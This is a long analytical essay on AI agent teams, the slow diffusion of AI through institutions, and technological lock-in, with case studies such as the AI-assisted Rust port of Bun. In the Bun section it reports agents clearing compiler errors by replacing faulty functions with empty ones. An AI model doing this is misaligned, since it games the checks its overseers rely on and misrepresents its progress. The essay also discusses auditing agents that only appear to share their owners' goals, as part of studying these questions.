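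This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got around this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and leaving a random selection to the new compiler, so that different agents hit different bugs.

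Carlini therefore acted as a manager of sorts, dividing the work when the agents could not. He says that most of his effort went into tests and other feedback. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he had to introduce stricter automatic checks. The compiler eventually built Linux for three types of processor, though it relied on GCC for one start-up step and the programs it produced ran slowly. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, notes that Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler developer from outside the company, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

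Agents working as equals failed in Cursor's experiment and mostly succeeded in Anthropic's, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and types of lock. The most likely explanation for the different results is that the tests in Anthropic's experiment had already divided the job into pieces and gave every agent the same standard of success. Without such tests, someone has to divide the work and define success. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that customers with many agents run short of management, planning and review, and that some have written scripts for Devins to manage other Devins.

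### Which frictions would shared goals remove?

These teams already had a common assignment, so the problems they ran into would probably survive among artificial minds with identical goals.

| Practice | If all agents shared one goal | What would still be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties | Unnecessary | Giving the agents the right goal |
| Bargaining over terms | Unnecessary | Agreeing who delivers what, and when |
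| Audits for cheating | Unnecessary once everyone could confirm that the goals matched | Some way of confirming it |
| Review for mistakes | Still necessary | Reviewers who don't share the author's blind spots |
| Planning | Still necessary | Dividing the work so that two agents don't decide the same question |
| Rules for shared files and computers | Still necessary | Deciding whose work goes first |

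Audits would be the hardest to give up. Shared goals save an organisation nothing if it can't tell which agents have them and which only appear to, and a few disloyal agents among thousands would be enough to justify checking them all. Until companies can inspect agents' goals more reliably, they will have to keep most of their safeguards against cheating, even if nearly all their agents are loyal.

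Bargaining also shows how much each side values a resource. When two teams want the same computers, their bids show how much each expects to gain. Agents with a shared goal could instead report their estimates honestly, but the estimates might still be wrong, and someone would have to compare them.

The only way to avoid the problems of dividing work would be to give it all to one mind. With a large enough context, that mind could hold an entire project and would never have to coordinate its edits with others. For work like the Minecraft tasks, in which each step depends on the one before, a single mind would usually be best. But it would have to do everything in sequence, so a company in a hurry might divide the work anyway and accept thousands of merge conflicts to finish sooner.

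## How far will human institutions set the pace?

Most of what a team of AI agents produces still goes to people, however well the team organises itself. A manager approves the code, a hospital buys the diagnostic tool, a regulator licenses the drug, and customers decide what to buy. These steps take time even after the inventing is done. The usual historical example is the electric motor. Some engineers saw its promise by 1900, but American factories took almost thirty more years to make full use of it.

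### Why factories waited for electricity

A typical factory of the early 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed.

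Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive.

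Electric motors supplied about a quarter of one per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1889, by Devine's figures. David (1990) put the share at under 5 per cent in 1899. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright 2003) put it at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

Paul David told this history in "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. He argued that factories were slow to electrify largely because their existing buildings still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric one would cost $80,000, plus $30,000 a year in loan payments for a new building. Someone starting a business has to pay for a building either way and should choose electricity. But the owner of the steam factory has already paid for his, so switching would raise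 his yearly costs from $100,000 to $110,000. He is right to wait for that reason, and an artificial mind in his position would wait too.

Other causes added to the delay. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large power stations began to replace factories' own generators. Few people knew how to design an electric factory. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David on the need to work out the details in many kinds of plant and so build up experienced architects and engineers.

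The largest gains came from redesigning the building and the work. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls. Owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the rest. Output per hour of labour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards. Electricity was only one cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that real wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before, so firms had a new reason to use labour well.

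AI could remove the shortage of experts, because developers can copy a skilled model. Owners would still face the same calculation wherever AI requires expensive new equipment. Office work requires less new equipment, but its procedures are designed for a person to perform each step. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval has changed roughly as little as the Taftville mill did when it installed its motor.

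### A speed limit at each stage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI may transform society, but they expect this to take decades.

Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, list separate limits on invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers crowd onto the same ideas, which slows invention. Innovation is slow because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough for a product. For diffusion, people first have to learn to use the product safely, and then organisations, laws and norms have to change around it. Faster invention alone would save little time if diffusion took much longer than invention.

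Narayanan also separates how many people use AI from how much they use it. According to figures he cites, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. From this he derives a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5 per cent.

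Much of the evidence for slow diffusion comes from work in which mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers had to learn from real roads and could not safely test an unreliable system there. Hospitals had trouble with a tool meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that the tool, made by the medical-records software company Epic, had missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in their hospital.

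Radiology is harder to explain. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says no identified ability at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain this, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

#### Does AI progress have to wait for users?

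Narayanan also thinks slow adoption will hold back the technology itself, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, takes this to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. As a possible reply, it suggests that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, in the laboratory, and that a system that became extremely good at them might need little feedback to advance elsewhere.

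The reply is strong for AI research. A company that develops a coding agent can use it the same afternoon, without approval from a purchasing department or an outside regulator. Human institutions could therefore delay AI's effect on hospitals by decades while hardly delaying the next model. The reply is weaker for nursing or building, because much of what an AI system would need to learn is in workplaces that AI companies don't run.

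#### What the authors have added since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described their worldview as "almost tautological" but worth stating because it contrasts with the belief in coming superintelligence. They also told readers who had moved towards their position out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the argument. Their response is consistent, since a theory about diffusion should not depend on one release, but it also makes the theory difficult to test.

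Their later work with coauthors is more concrete. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 90 per cent right. If it always fails on the same kind of claim, the insurer can send those 100 to a person. If its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all 1,000, so the agent saves far less work even though its accuracy is the same.

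### Could AI join a firm like a new employee?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejects slow diffusion as an explanation for AI's limited use, calling it "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He argues that if a model really worked like a person, firms would find it easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could start another copy of a model they had already tested.

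Patel illustrates the missing ability with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher said anyone could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and every job contains many such small judgements. A person learns them at work, while a developer would have to build a training programme for each one. Perhaps nobody has identified the abilities that keep radiologists employed because nobody has listed all the small things they do.

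Patel also argued that if AI matched human workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, far more than AI companies were earning. This is weaker evidence, because revenue would also be low if companies were slow to buy AI or if competition kept prices down. If several companies sold equally good artificial accountants, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, however much their work was worth.

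Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes, says that advanced AI could join an economy quickly in the same way that skilled and enterprising immigrants do. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he defines such an AI as one that could do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, learning new skills and operating unfamiliar robots after little practice. He says today's language models would fail badly at founding a company and running it for years. He accuses many economists of treating the future system as ordinary capital, like a moulding machine that sits idle until someone finds a use for it.

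*Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* made a similar argument in 2024, pointing out that people were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after the first practical steam engine. Railways even increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between the station and the farm. One commenter replied that the forecast depends on the comparison: if AI is like a new technology, it should take decades to integrate, but if it is like an educated immigrant, it might take years, months or weeks.

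Another commenter, who runs the website Gwern.net, described a very fast case of adoption. He had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for his site, which would have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist that night. But few hospital purchases are like this one, in which he was the buyer, the user and the judge of quality, and an ugly letter would have hurt nobody.

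Immigrants also face more obstacles than Byrnes's question suggests. An excellent foreign surgeon may still have to pass examinations and repeat years of supervised training before operating alone in the United States. Immigrants can also sign contracts, be sued and go to prison. Unless the law changes, an AI system can do none of these, so somebody else has to answer for its work and will probably want to check it.

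AI could avoid some of this by working for new companies instead of old ones. In the factory example, the newcomer chose electricity immediately while the established owner waited. A new accounting firm designed around AI would have no old procedures to change and might take customers from firms that do. Where the law restricts who may enter a business, as in medicine and banking, established firms would have more time to adapt.

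### How to tell which side is right

Both sides think today's AI falls short of a good employee, so low use today is consistent with both views. They disagree about what would happen once AI could do the whole job. The best evidence would come from changing either the AI or the institution while keeping the other the same.

| What happens | If institutions set the pace | If missing abilities set the pace |
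|---|---|---|
| A new model learns much better on the job | Firms take years to change how they use it | Use rises sharply within months |
| New firms and old firms get the same model | New firms gain far more | Both have trouble with the same tasks |
| A firm removes approvals but keeps the same model | Useful output rises | Mistakes rise and the firm restores the checks |
| Two jobs are equally hard for AI, but only one needs a licence | The unlicensed job changes much sooner | Both change at about the same time |

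None of these tests would be perfect. For example, a new firm may attract unusually capable staff, and a licensed job may involve dangers that make it harder in practice.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a broader test. If labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies. If AI overwhelms them within months, it has probably broken with that pattern. The test would show whether institutions were keeping up with AI, but not whether they were slowing its development.

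Experts surveyed in 2023 expected the full automation of labour to come very long after AI became capable of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. This gap would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor if the answers were stable, but the median date for full automation had been 2164 in the survey a year earlier. Rewording a question without changing its subject can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

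### What happens when firms use AI

People have adopted AI much faster on their own than through their employers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026.

If that share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in March 2031. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each month, it will reach 50 per cent around spring 2029. Either would be fast compared with electric motors, which took about twenty years to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to 50 per cent. But the comparison favours AI, because the Census figure counts firms and the motor figure counts power. In the Census figure, a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as one that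 has reorganised all its work around AI.

Large companies have gone further without clear financial results. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This resembles the long period when factories had motors but kept their old layouts, though it would also fit Patel's view that the agents can't yet do enough. The measure is also crude, since a firm whose gain grew from 1 per cent of profit to 10 per cent would be counted the same way in both years.

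Software is the best place to look for delays that come after the work itself is done, because AI has changed programming more than most jobs. In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, output doubled among 802 developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper estimate, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.15).

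Human review could produce such a gap. A team might write 40 changes a day and have reviewers who can check 50. If AI doubles the writing to 80, the team can release 50 changes a day, only 25 per cent more than before, and the review queue grows by 30 a day. After twenty working days, 600 changes are waiting, enough to occupy the reviewers for twelve days. If the AI wrote even faster, the queue would grow faster, but the team would still release 50 changes a day.

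But review may not have caused the gap between coding and releases. Some of the extra code may have been poor, or developers may have used AI for experiments they never meant to release. The flat downloads also suggest that people have limited use for new software, which removing review would not change.

### Would competition remove the reviewers?

A firm whose rivals have stopped checking AI's work has an obvious reason to stop too. Whether it should do so depends on how much review costs, how many mistakes reviewers catch, and who is harmed by the ones they miss.

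Suppose each review costs a firm $20 in wages and $30 in delay. The AI makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of jobs, the reviewer catches half of these, and each one missed costs the firm $5,000. A review then saves the firm an average of $25 but costs it $50, so the firm will probably stop reviewing. If each missed mistake also costs other people $10,000, a review saves $75 in total and is worth doing. Merchant shipowners made a similar choice when they issued bad citrus juice, because the sailors bore most of the harm.

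If AI improved until serious mistakes occurred in only 0.1 per cent of jobs, the review would prevent just $7.50 of harm in total, and paying $50 for it would be wasteful. It would then make sense to remove some people from the approval chain. The danger is that competition would push firms to remove them before mistakes became that rare, or in work where one mistake could cost far more than $15,000.

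Financial markets show that competition can lead institutions to give up human approval of individual decisions. Trading programs now buy and sell far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Exchanges still let programs trade without a person approving each order, and they rely partly on automatic limits that halt trading when prices move too far.

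People might similarly stop approving individual results and instead decide what AI may do. Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying work and controlling AI, and Carlini already worked this way on his compiler project. This lets one person supervise far more work, but makes them less likely to notice a mistake that no test covers.

A legal requirement can stop the race within a country. If every hospital must have a doctor approve a treatment, no hospital loses patients to a rival that has stopped using doctors. Countries have no common regulator, so a government might weaken its rules for fear that another country would get ahead.

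#### Delays worth keeping

Some institutional delays produce information. If the navy's Sick and Hurt Board had required a test of Lind's boiled concentrate at sea before issuing it, it would have delayed a remedy that didn't work. Requiring a second signature from an official who has not read the file delays good and bad proposals equally and produces no information.

Safety testing is most valuable when its result could change the decision and the harm would be hard to reverse. A company can reasonably test a new software menu on its customers because it can withdraw a confusing one within an hour. But it can't withdraw a drug from people who have already taken it, or recover a dangerous model after publishing the file. In such cases, the people who would gain from a quick release should not be the only ones who decide when testing is finished.

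Removing rules can speed up diffusion but create other problems. David and Wright credit part of America's electrification to political changes that let power companies largely escape regulation by town governments, which helped investment flow into large holding companies. Some of these collapsed in the Depression, and Congress restricted holding companies in 1935. Regulation can also speed up diffusion, as when a 2000 law made electronic signatures valid across the United States, so firms no longer had to wonder whether a court would accept them.

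Governments could shorten some delays without weakening the tests. AI could prepare applications and check them for missing evidence, and regulators could hire more examiners or start reviewing a product while it is still in development. These changes wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year, but they could remove months of delay between the end of the trial and the review of its results.

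## Would artificial minds get stuck with flawed designs?

The American factory owners who put off electrification could expect their old buildings to wear out, but some designs outlast every piece of equipment that uses them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. The English engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that width, or gauge, for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. None of the equipment from those years is still running, and most engineers have preferred a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. Rails and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit the parts that remain, and each new line has to fit its neighbours.

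The best-known theory of lock-in assumes that everyone involved is rational, so artificial minds might get stuck with flawed designs even if they were less stubborn and better informed than people.

### How chance can pick the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the theory in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two designs, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each user picks the design worth more to him and keeps it. Its worth depends partly on how well it suits him and partly on how many people already use it, because makers improve with practice and users benefit from sharing a design. Half of the users prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

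In Puffert's version of the numbers, a user who prefers A values the two designs as follows, where *n* is the number of earlier users of each:

A: 10 + 0.1 × n(A)

B: 8 + 0.1 × n(B)

A user who prefers A by 2 units will choose B if it is more than 20 users ahead, because each earlier user adds 0.1 units to an option's value. Users who prefer B will choose it too, so B's lead can only grow. A wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 users ahead.

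Until that happens, the lead rises and falls at random. From an even start, each design has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and it takes an average of 441 users for one to win. But if the first ten users all prefer A, its chance of winning rises to 74 per cent, although neither design has changed. Arthur compares this to an island where cars arrive before there is any rule of the road, and a chance event such as a dog running into the street might help decide which side everyone ends up driving on.

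Lock-in doesn't happen if a design becomes less attractive as more people use it. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites, so it usually shares the market with other sources.

Arthur also showed how a worse design could win. Suppose the first user would get 10 units of value from A and only 4 from B, but each earlier user of A adds 0.1 to its value, while each earlier user of B adds 0.3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever chooses B. The first hundred users get 1,495 units in total, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

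Arthur assumed that these users knew exactly what each design was worth when they chose, so none of them makes a mistake. The bad outcome comes from how their choices combine, and perfect reasoners in the same position would make the same choices.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people can often avoid getting stuck with the worse design. A firm that owns B and knows how good it will become can pay early users to choose it and charge later users more. In this example, payments totaling 63 units across the first twenty users would make B as attractive as A to the next user. Artificial minds that forecast well and make agreements easily could do this more often than people have.

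Puffert replies that in the historical cases nobody could tell which design would turn out better, so nobody knew which to subsidise. More intelligence would reduce that ignorance, but some would remain until somebody had built and used both designs.

Better forecasting could make lock-in happen sooner. In the contest between the VHS and Betamax video recorder systems, suppliers and shops increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse. Artificial minds that predicted one another accurately might settle on a standard within hours, before anyone had learned which design was better.

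### How much worse are the designs that won?

The evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is a bad design is fairly weak. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the type bars on his early typewriter from jamming. The arrangement stayed even though the mechanism soon changed. Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became standard because schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, so more people learned QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never caught on, although early experiments seemed to show that it was much faster.

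Liebowitz and Margolis called those experiments dubious in 1990. They cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, too little to pay for retraining typists. The design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also suggested that manufacturers could have taught people to type on rival keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did. David's account of how QWERTY won is therefore still plausible, but the loss from using QWERTY is small. An AI agent would avoid that loss because it can send text without pressing keys.

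Nuclear reactors are a more expensive case. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan argued that ordinary "light-water" reactors became dominant because of the Cold War. Engineers had developed them for submarines, and the American government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear power quickly. Engineers then gained more experience with the same design from each plant, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. He had good evidence that early events favoured the light-water reactor, but much weaker evidence that a better reactor lost, because nobody developed the rivals that far.

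Britain's coal wagons, which stayed very small until after the Second World War, are the strongest case of the three. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. Another historian, Van Vleck, had argued that the small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited.

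The railways could not simply buy better wagons, because collieries owned many of the old ones and the law required the railways either to carry them or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The problem soon ended after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Sensible managers had put up with the small wagons for decades because they lacked the power to change everyone's wagons at once.

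### Why cheap conversion may not be enough

Users who want to leave a flawed design may face two obstacles. One is the resources each user must spend to convert, and the other is the effort needed to coordinate enough users to move together.

Converting a flawed machine to a better design is an investment. At 5 per cent interest, a conversion that gains 1 unit a year forever is worth 20 units today (1/0.05), so the machine's owner should refuse it if it costs 30 and accept it if it costs 10. If AI cuts the cost from 30 to 10, a design that seemed permanent can disappear quickly, even if no one has become more open-minded.

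The need to coordinate can block a change even when switching is free. Suppose that 100 firms use design A. Design B is better by 1 unit a year, but each firm also gains 0.1 units a year for every other firm that uses the same design. A firm that switches alone gains 1 unit a year and loses 9.9. A firm benefits from switching only after at least 45 others have switched, even though every firm would be 1 unit a year better off if all switched together.

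Artificial minds could get stuck with flawed designs less often. A company that runs ten thousand copies of an agent can switch them all to a new design on the same night because it controls every copy, much as nationalisation put Britain's railways and collieries under one owner. But it can't give orders to another company's agents, so rivals would still have to negotiate any change they needed to make together.

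The other way is translation. If AI agents can convert files or messages between two designs, a firm that moves alone can still deal with the firms it left behind. If translation preserves nine-tenths of the benefit of sharing a design, the first firm to move loses only 0.99 units and gains 1, so moving is worthwhile even if nobody follows. Translation would also make lock-in less likely to begin. In Arthur's first example, a design would need a lead of 200 users instead of 20 before everyone chose it.

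Translating between standards would work well for software, accounts and documents, but poorly for heavy equipment. An ordinary train can't run on rails of the wrong width. Converting Spain's railways to the gauge used in France would cost an estimated $5 billion, mostly for physical work.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Converting a computer program from one programming language to another used to be very expensive. The conversion of Bun, which Genewein and colleagues used as an example of AI's speed, is the best evidence that this cost has fallen. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in a language called Zig, which requires programmers to specify when the computer should release memory. Bun's programmers kept making mistakes with this, so the program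 leaked memory and sometimes crashed.

The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says his team would never have attempted it. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, explains that such projects tend to overrun because programmers keep adding features to the old version, which the new version then has to copy, so a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

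He did it with AI agents between 3 and 14 May 2026, running up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time. He first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to expressing Zig code in Rust. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, and two others, which saw only the finished changes, looked for reasons it would not work.

At first none of it worked, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents undid one another's work. Others removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions. He then had the agents repair the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a different language from the program, so he could use them unchanged.

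The AI port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, doing it by hand would have cost $900,000. At 5 per cent interest, the manual port would have had to save $45,000 a year to be worthwhile, while the AI port needed to save only $8,250.

#### What went wrong afterwards

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. In one case the Rust compiler removed a safety check from the finished program, along with necessary code that the programmer had put inside the check.

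Another fault shows that a faithful translation can carry over old errors. The agents left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed because of a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version into Rust.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so tests by outsiders are useful. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' software on Bun, repeated a task that had been leaking memory. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096. In July, before the Rust version's official release, Willison found it already running inside Claude Code on his own computer.

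The first update after that release fixed 202 issues, according to Bun. This figure is weak evidence of the port's quality, because large programs always have faults and many of these issues may be older than the port.

#### What Bun escaped and what it kept

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not (quoted in Willison 2026). This is probably right for programs like Bun. But Gergely points out that porting Bun to another language took an engineer who knew the program very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot of money without knowing the result. Many old programs have few tests, and the people who understood them have retired. Agents would have to work out what such a program is supposed to do before they could tell whether a translation was correct.

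Bun also kept most of its design. Sumner told the agents to preserve its structure so his team could still understand the code, which he planned to improve gradually later. The port shows that AI can move a design into a better programming language with little effort, but replacing the design is harder.

Bun is still tied to an older program, Node.js, because a huge amount of JavaScript code depends on how Node.js behaves. Rewriting Bun cannot remove that dependence. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, report that they added 1,517 tests from Node.js to make Bun imitate it more closely. AI had made conversion easier, but not all of Bun's users had moved away from the old standard, so the developers still had good reason to copy it.

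AI may also create new dependence. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects control over AI-based software production to become strategically important. A company that rewrites its programs every year with one supplier's model might easily change its programming language but be unable to do without the model. This has already been a practical concern, since American export controls had temporarily made the model used for the port unavailable when Gergely met Sumner afterward.

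### Chips that favour old ideas

AI research can get stuck with a design, as railways did with their track gauge. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out many of the basic methods for training neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became popular only in the 2010s, after researchers began running them on graphics chips developed mainly for video games.

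The feedback has become stronger since then. Neural networks use a lot of matrix multiplication, so manufacturers built chips that do it fast. The transformer, introduced in 2017, suits these chips because it can process all the words of a training passage at once. Its success gave manufacturers more reason to build chips for it.

Existing chips could make it hard for any researcher, human or artificial, to recognise a better method. Suppose a new kind of network needs only half as many calculations as a transformer, but existing chips do those calculations at a fifth of the speed. The network would take 2.5 times as long to train, so it would look worse in any experiment that compared training times. An AI system might recognise the network's advantage by counting calculations instead of hours. Its owner would still need new chips to benefit, and somebody would have to design them, manufacture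 them and write software for them before the method was proven.

Some inventors adapt their ideas to the hardware instead. The designers of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that appeared in 2023, arranged its calculations to run well on graphics chips. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't help with ideas that cannot be adapted. Nobody knows how good those ideas would have been, and the evidence is incomplete for the same reason as in Cowan's study of reactors.

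### Conventions among language models

Agents that had no history with a design could still create a new lock-in among themselves. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They put language models into groups of 24 to 200 agents and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered only their own recent games, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

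The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. An agent that had recently succeeded with one name was likely to use it again, which gave the agent's next partner a reason to adopt that name too. This is the feedback in Arthur's model, and it required no human habits, pride or laziness.

Some groups tended to settle on particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start, so the outcome was not entirely due to chance. A minority that always used a different name could also convert the whole group if it was large enough, though the size needed varied greatly between models.

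All the names were equally good, so the experiment does not show that agents would keep a bad convention. Changing names also took no extra work, which must have made it easier for a minority to succeed. If thousands of agents had written programs, contracts and records around one convention, a minority would have much more trouble changing it. Agents may also bring conventions from training, as Cursor's agents did when they avoided changing core code.

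### Does software decay?

Old software often becomes harder to change, even though the stored file stays the same. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Robin Hanson says large software systems rot until their owners throw them away, and that tidying the code only delays this. He compares software to companies, which also decline, and suggests that society stays healthy by replacing them. He expects emulated minds to age for a similar reason.

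Programs decay because people keep changing them. A programmer who adds a feature quickly may make one part of the program depend on the details of another. After years of this, even a small repair can break something far away. If each repair has a probability *q* of creating a new fault, then getting rid of one original fault takes an average of:

1 / (1 − q) repairs

That is 1.25 repairs at *q* = 0.2 and 5 at *q* = 0.8. If each repair creates more than one new fault on average, repairing the program adds faults faster than it removes them.

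This cause comes mostly from the problem itself, so AI programmers would face it too. They might handle it better than people because they can read a whole program before changing it and don't get bored with tidying code, but they might also handle it worse because they can add code so quickly. Carlini's agents, for example, often broke existing features of their compiler while adding new ones.

Early measurements suggest that AI has made software decay faster. GitClear, a company that analyses programmers' work, reported in 2025 that copied code was becoming more common and that programmers were reorganising existing code less often. When code has been copied, programmers have to correct any mistake in several places. GitClear could not establish that AI caused the whole change, and it sells tools for measuring code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) is better evidence because it compared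 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that did not. The projects using Cursor produced code faster at first. That gain faded, but their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic checkers.

People supervised most of that work, and the AI models were much weaker than those of 2026. Bun's recent maintenance is more encouraging. A testing program feeds Bun's code unusual input all day and sends any failure to Claude, which writes a repair for a person to review. Sumner reported that 100 billion runs had led to about 15 repairs. But this testing finds crashes, and a program can decay for years without crashing, with each new feature taking a little longer to add than the one before.

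If AI makes rewriting cheap enough, owners may not need to stop the decay. They could replace a program every year, much as Hanson suggests people already replace old companies. The replacement would have to do everything people rely on, including things nobody wrote down or tested. That would be easiest if the agents kept the old design, as they did with Bun, but then they would also keep many of the causes of its decay.

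### Goals that never wear out

Decay is also useful because it helps people get rid of bad institutions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what would happen if advanced AI let an institution avoid decay. Human institutions drift from their original goals as founders die, successors reinterpret their instructions and members stop believing in them. An institution run by AI could store an exact description of its goals, or even emulations of its founders, and consult them whenever a question came up. It could also compare its AI systems with saved copies and replace any that had changed.

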